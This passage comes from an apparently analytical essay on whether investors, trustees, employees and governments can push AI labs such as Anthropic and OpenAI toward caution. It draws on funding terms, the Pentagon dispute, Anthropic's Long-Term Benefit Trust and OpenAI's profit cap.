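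Investors could do far more damage by refusing to fund the lab at all. A lab that spends $45 billion a year more than it takes in and has $15 billion left would run out of money in four months without new funding. It would have to cancel chip orders, lay people off or borrow on whatever terms it could get, and postponing one model might harm it less than any of these.

The same refusal would have little effect on a lab with plenty of cash, as Anthropic had after its listing. It would also fail if other investors stepped in. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that they usually do, because a profitable project rarely lacks investors. They recommend paying for worthwhile projects that would otherwise lose money. For example, an investor worried about the invented lab could offer to pay for three more months of testing. This would subsidize the lab rather than discipline it, but it might be more likely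 to work than refusing to invest.

### Would the lab believe the threat?

An investor's threat is credible if the investor would still want to carry it out after the lab ignored it. Suppose a fund threatens to leave an oversubscribed round unless the lab changes a model's release date. If the fund left, another would buy the shares, so it would lose its expected profit without changing the date. The lab knows this, so it will probably ignore the threat.

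An investor's threat to sell shares on the stock market is more believable, because the investor can sell in seconds at a fair price, but selling does very little to the lab. The threats that would hurt the lab most, such as a large investor withholding money or a supplier withholding chips, are also expensive for whoever carries them out.

A fund can make its threat more credible by committing to it in advance. For example, it could promise its clients in writing that it won't buy shares in a lab that releases a model without an outside safety review. The fund would lose clients if it broke that promise, so the lab would have reason to take it seriously. Broccardo and colleagues assume that investors can commit to leaving and that everyone knows who has left. They find that exit is even less effective without those assumptions.

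Investors who already dislike the price can most easily threaten to walk away, since they would lose little by doing so. Those who hesitated over OpenAI's shares in late 2026 were in this position, but apparently did not use it to ask for a safety commitment.

### Could investors act together?

A single fund's refusal usually isn't enough, and each fund would prefer the others to bear the cost of refusing. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 270 smaller investors alongside its largest ones in March 2026. Organising that many would be slow, and the hypothetical release is only a month away. Investors might also worry about antitrust law, since rival funds that agree to refuse a company money could be accused of a boycott.

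A few large investors could organise much more easily. Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia promised most of the money in OpenAI's March 2026 round, so those three could easily have wrecked it by withdrawing. But Amazon and Nvidia are also OpenAI's suppliers. This is unhelpful for safety, because the investors who could most easily act together also profit most directly from rapid development.

Employees could be better allies than other investors, as they were in the campaign to bring Altman back to OpenAI (recalled in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker, 2026). In the invented case, many employees already oppose the release. If they threatened to resign and investors threatened to withhold money, the lab would risk losing both the staff and the money it needs to build its next model. However, employees often own shares too, and Coxon had to give up his to leave.

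### What have investors asked labs to do?

The best-documented case of investors pressing a lab over its safeguards comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow every lawful use of their models, but Anthropic refused to let Claude power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance in the United States. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which he said would force all government contractors to stop using its technology in any part of their business.

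Investors wanted to avoid that label, according to seven people cited in Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the dispute with Amodei. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and one source said the firms were also talking to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration.

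The investors told Anthropic they supported it but wanted it to find a solution. Reuters did not report any of them asking Anthropic to drop its limits or threatening to withhold money. Some were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised Pentagon officials, and one person described the trouble as "an ego and diplomacy problem". Some also recognised that if he appeared to give in, he would alienate employees and customers who admired his position.

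The six investors who spoke to Mathews disagreed with one another. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap did not agree with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought that America's adversaries would accept far fewer limits. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic overall, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.

Anthropic had not backed down when these reports appeared in March, and the dispute was still unresolved in June, according to Axios. Meanwhile, investors had put another $65 billion into the company. Several of the conditions for investor discipline were present. Investors knew about the dispute, had a lot of money at stake and could speak to the chief executive directly. But they disagreed about what they wanted, and none is known to have made a threat.

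The investors also pushed Anthropic toward compromise with a customer that wanted fewer restrictions. The Pentagon contract was worth only about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but investors became involved because the dispute threatened sales to other businesses. They might have reacted just as quickly to a safety failure that drove customers away, but the failure in the invented case is different, because customers there are probably waiting for the model.

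Investors on the outside have demanded more caution. SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, urged Anthropic to delay its listing over safety concerns, according to the Investing.com story *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. It also asked Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, two of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the sale. On 10 November 2026, it published a letter urging prospective investors to be careful. Anthropic listed nine days later, at a price above its planned range.

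The listing was a sensible target for SOC because it needed banks and thousands of willing buyers, and a company about to sell shares has more reason than usual to care what investors think. But the banks stood to earn large fees from the sale, and investors who took SOC's advice left more shares for others to buy.

Investors have also used shareholder proposals at large technology companies. In December 2023, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft's shareholders to vote for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. The proposal won about a fifth of the votes. Alphabet's shareholders rejected a similar proposal the following year. Both proposals were for reports, so passing them would not have stopped either company from releasing a model.

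### The warnings of autumn 2026

Investors had many chances to object in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei and Altman both called for AI development to slow down (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). A week later, *Will Anthropic's $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (The Irish Times, 2026) warned that investors' demands could conflict with the industry's own safety warnings.

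On the day Anthropic listed, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement. Nolan reported that Coxon was among them. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), Nobel and Turing prize winners had just signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, also signed it.

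Apart from SOC, no investor is known to have made a public demand in response. Investors did resist Anthropic's price in early November, but the Wall Street Journal attributed this to a sharp fall in technology shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk*. Two weeks later, the company ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion.

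Mills's report on employees' fears came out five days after the listing, so it is a rough test of how shareholders react to such news. By 4 December Anthropic's shares were well above their listing price. Too much else moved the price in those ten days to isolate the article's effect, but if any shareholders sold because of it, they did no lasting damage to the share price.

### Could investors be applying pressure in private?

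Investors may care about safety despite this thin public record, since those who want to influence a lab have good reason to do so quietly. A public complaint could lower the value of their shares, and the lab might leave them out of its next funding round. According to *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026), one investor said during the dispute that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing, and another feared that speaking up would make matters worse with the administration.

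Investors can also influence a lab without saying anything. Its managers might postpone a model because they expect investors to object, which would leave no letter or email as evidence. For example, OpenAI was trying to raise money when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Concern about how investors would react to an accident might have contributed, although the model's failure to meet OpenAI's safety standards is enough to explain the decision.

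Still, investors would find it hard to hide a regular practice of making private demands. Suppose each demand has a 30% chance of becoming public within a year. Two demands would stay secret about half the time (49%), but ten would all stay secret less than 3% of the time. The real chances are unknown, and the same few discreet lawyers might keep all ten quiet. But the Pentagon talks reached the press within days, and so did OpenAI's request that investors avoid its rivals. The lack of similar reports about safety is therefore fairly good evidence that investors do not often make such demands, but weak evidence that none ever has.

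Some private demands may emerge only in court. Altman's messages about asking investors for a "soft promise" took more than three years to become public, and did so only because Musk sued.

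## Is a lab safer when its investors are weak?

If investors rarely ask for caution, the public might be safer when investors have little power over a lab. Managers who can ignore their investors can delay a dangerous model without losing their jobs. This argument assumes that investors mostly want growth, that growth sometimes conflicts with caution, and that a lab that can refuse its investors will be more careful. There is good evidence for the first two claims but much less for the third.

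### Why protect a lab from its investors?

Investors' contracts are the clearest evidence that they want growth. Rijo found that Google could tie some of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. No published funding condition at either lab concerns safety.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, argues more generally that ordinary companies encourage directors to put shareholders' financial interests first, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and the company often pays them in shares. Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining with the company, but the general public cannot, even though an AI accident could harm the public badly.

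Anthropic worried that profit could conflict with safety in rare decisions with extreme consequences, such as whether to check a new model carefully for catastrophic risks or rush to be first to market. It did not argue that the two usually conflict. It needs commercial success to pay for the advanced models it uses for safety research, and it expected the Trust to stay out of everyday business.

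Elon Musk made a similar point while suing OpenAI in 2026. He testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that his own company, xAI, had the same problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The admission about xAI deserves a little more weight because, unlike the general claim, it did not help his lawsuit.

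Even investors who prefer caution may be unable to preserve it. Suppose a lab's shares are worth $100 under careful managers and would be worth $120 under reckless ones. A buyer offers $110 a share and, once it has a majority, can force everyone else to sell at the same price. A shareholder with 0.01% of the company knows their choice almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so they may as well take the extra $10. If most shareholders reason this way, the reckless buyer gets the lab. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this "amoral drift" in 2017.

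Anthropic's founders can block such a takeover because they control 50.1% of the general vote. Two people familiar with the plan told The Information that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Investors also seem to have lost a board seat of their own when the company listed. Until then, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, according to loops (2026) in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*. After the listing, the founders could outvote all other shareholders on that seat too.

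### What OpenAI's profit cap was for

OpenAI said it capped investors' returns in 2019 mainly because it needed far more money than donors would give and wanted its mission to come before investors' profits. It also allowed only a minority of the non-profit's directors to own stakes in the for-profit arm, and barred those with stakes from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

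In a lawsuit about whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, Musk said he recalled early discussions of a profit limit and of closing the for-profit arm once OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. He told the court that "the tail shouldn't wag the dog", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

A cap on returns can make an investor more cautious, but only after the investment has done extremely well. Suppose an investor can receive at most $1 billion, and OpenAI is considering a release with a 95% chance of raising the company's value by half and a 5% chance of destroying it.

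| Value of the stake before the release, ignoring the cap | Expected value after it, without a cap | Expected payout after it, with the cap | Would the capped investor favour the release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 million | $285 million | $285 million | Yes |
| $2 billion | $2.85 billion | $950 million | No, because it already has $1 billion |

The cap makes no difference when the stake is worth $200 million, but at $2 billion the investor has nothing left to gain and $1 billion to lose, so it should oppose even a small risk. OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, before most of its investors could have come close to that position.

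### Does freedom from investors make a lab careful?

Anthropic has passed up some business. It restricted access to its Mythos model and told investors it had chosen not to build image and video generators so it could use its computing power for research and safety, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reposted Reuters report. However, a company short of chips might also skip video generation because a coding assistant is more profitable. Investors did not visibly resist either decision, so neither shows that Anthropic needed protection from them.

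Anthropic warned in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests. But Mowshowitz thought the company had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business. If he is right, the founders still cared what investors thought even when they were about to secure lasting control.

Protecting a lab's founders from shareholders does not remove the pressure from rivals. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company told investors it would lose to competitors if it failed to do so. Huo reported that Amodei had called for slower development, but Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would unilaterally let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

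A lab can also use its leverage to grow faster. Anthropic and OpenAI raised enormous sums without giving investors much control, then committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. OpenAI also sought an advantage over its rivals by asking investors not to back them. Investors who hesitate over the price might slow a lab down without meaning to, because a lab that raises less money can buy fewer chips.

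The founders have a lot to gain from growth too. Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in shares and options, but his existing stake of about 2% was worth far more, roughly $35 billion after Anthropic's first day of trading. If he gives away 80% as promised, he would still have about $7 billion, and would gain another $7 billion if the company doubled in value. He may care more about his influence over AI than about money, but that could also tempt him to move quickly.

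### Weak investors and unaccountable managers

Taking power away from investors does not give it to the public. The law professor Jesse Fried criticised a similar arrangement at Ben & Jerry's, where the parent company, Unilever, had let an independent board protect the ice-cream brand's social mission. According to Fortune (2026), Fried said the board's members "could do whatever they wanted" and were hard to remove.

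In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states then sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' investments in Unilever, which owned the brand. Unilever eventually sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the territories. People disagree about whether the boycott was right, but a board that investors cannot remove is also free to make bad decisions. The sale also let Unilever get around the board, so the board's protection was incomplete.

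Investors may favour caution if they fear lawsuits or a public backlash. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Ya Libnan notes that the company had resisted shareholder activists who had tried for years to raise the issue at its annual meetings. They could not win a vote because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes.

Meta's other shareholders might not have forced a change either, since the company was very profitable and many of them probably opposed the activists. Still, some of Meta's investors did ask for more caution than its well-insulated founder wanted. A similar bill would hurt a lab's shareholders too, though it might cover only part of the harm.

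### Can Anthropic's trustees say no?

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, which makes them more independent than its founders or investors. But Anthropic's board chose the first five, and existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company puts it. In January 2026 the trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. He left in August to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to avoid upsetting it, though his move doesn't prove that Cuéllar was too friendly to management.

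The Trust has also lost expertise in AI safety. One of its first members was Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI systems under human control. At the listing, the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. The four have plenty of experience running large institutions, but Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

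The trustees have used their power to elect directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. They are not publicly known to have removed a director or stopped a release.

They also left one of their four board seats empty for months. Jay Kreps resigned from it in May 2026, and loops found it still vacant on 7 October. The board then had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and the company's charter at the time usually let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie. If the two groups had disagreed about a release, he could have decided it, even though the Trust had the right to elect a majority.

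### Could shareholders override the Trust?

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic wanted a way to fix mistakes in an untested design. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) also describes this rising threshold.

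Anthropic did not publish the percentages of shareholder votes needed to remove the Trust's powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, criticized this omission and argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. The threshold matters because a few large investors might be able to remove the Trust's powers if 60% of the votes were enough, while an investor with just over 5% could block the removal if 95% were required.

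The 2026 filings made it somewhat clearer who can override the Trust. In the charter in force before the listing, loops found no way for shareholders to do so, and concluded that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement. On 22 October the Wall Street Journal still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed, in a report that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Four days later Anthropic published its full registration statement, the source of Mowshowitz's finding that founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

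Outside investors are probably a smaller threat to the Trust than critics feared in 2024. If the original override counts general votes, investors could not use it without the founders. But this is little help if the founders want to release a dangerous model and most employees agree.

Zinner reports that the final prospectus also requires additional approval for one of the four directors elected by the Trust. The trustees can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on their own, one short of a majority.

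The Trust's power to block decisions directly is also unclear. Bilanz reports that it can stop important ones, while Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only a right to advance notice of certain major actions. Such notice would give the trustees time to persuade or replace their directors, but it is weaker than a veto.

### OpenAI's non-profit board

The non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but employees and Microsoft helped to reverse the decision within days. The board had also had trouble finding out what the company was doing, and it could not stop releases it didn't know about. Former director Shivon Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

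OpenAI has since given a safety and security committee the power to hold back models. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on the non-profit's board. In November 2025 he told the Associated Press that the committee could request a delay until the company had put certain protections in place. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Secrecy may help the committee get honest answers from staff, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the committee is active.

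OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company can stop a release. But CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to OpenAI as a whole, so it is not evidence that Kolter's committee overruled anyone.

### Employees and governments

Employees have sometimes made an AI company more restrained. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. So employees can win a concession but may have to keep defending it. OpenAI's employees used the same kind of pressure in 2023 to bring Altman back.

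Governments can force a lab to act even if its investors and staff disagree. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks, until it had added age checks and clearer privacy choices. State attorneys general also influenced OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. In neither case did officials have to judge whether a new model was too dangerous, and many governments lack the technical knowledge to do that.

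Public hearings can at least help officials learn more. In October 2026, former researchers, including Jacob Coxon, warned the New York City Council about losing control of AI. Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was. Governments may also push a lab to set fewer limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

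### What evidence would help settle the question?

The best evidence that insulation from investors makes a lab safer would be a costly delay that investors opposed. Suppose Anthropic held back a finished model for six months and lost $20 billion in sales, while its largest shareholders demanded that it release the model. If the founders refused and kept their jobs because of their votes, insulation would have made a clear difference. The evidence would be stronger if a lab with more powerful investors had released a similar model.

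If investors had tried to stop a risky release, that would be evidence for giving them more power, especially if they had warned about harm to the public before anything went wrong. An objection that the model would lose money, or a lawsuit filed only after an accident, would be much weaker evidence.

It would also help to know what the Trust's directors do when they disagree with Amodei. The Trust would look like a real replacement for investor control if they delayed a model against his wishes and the founders accepted the decision. It would look much weaker if the founders and employees overruled the directors, or if another empty seat let Amodei break the tie.
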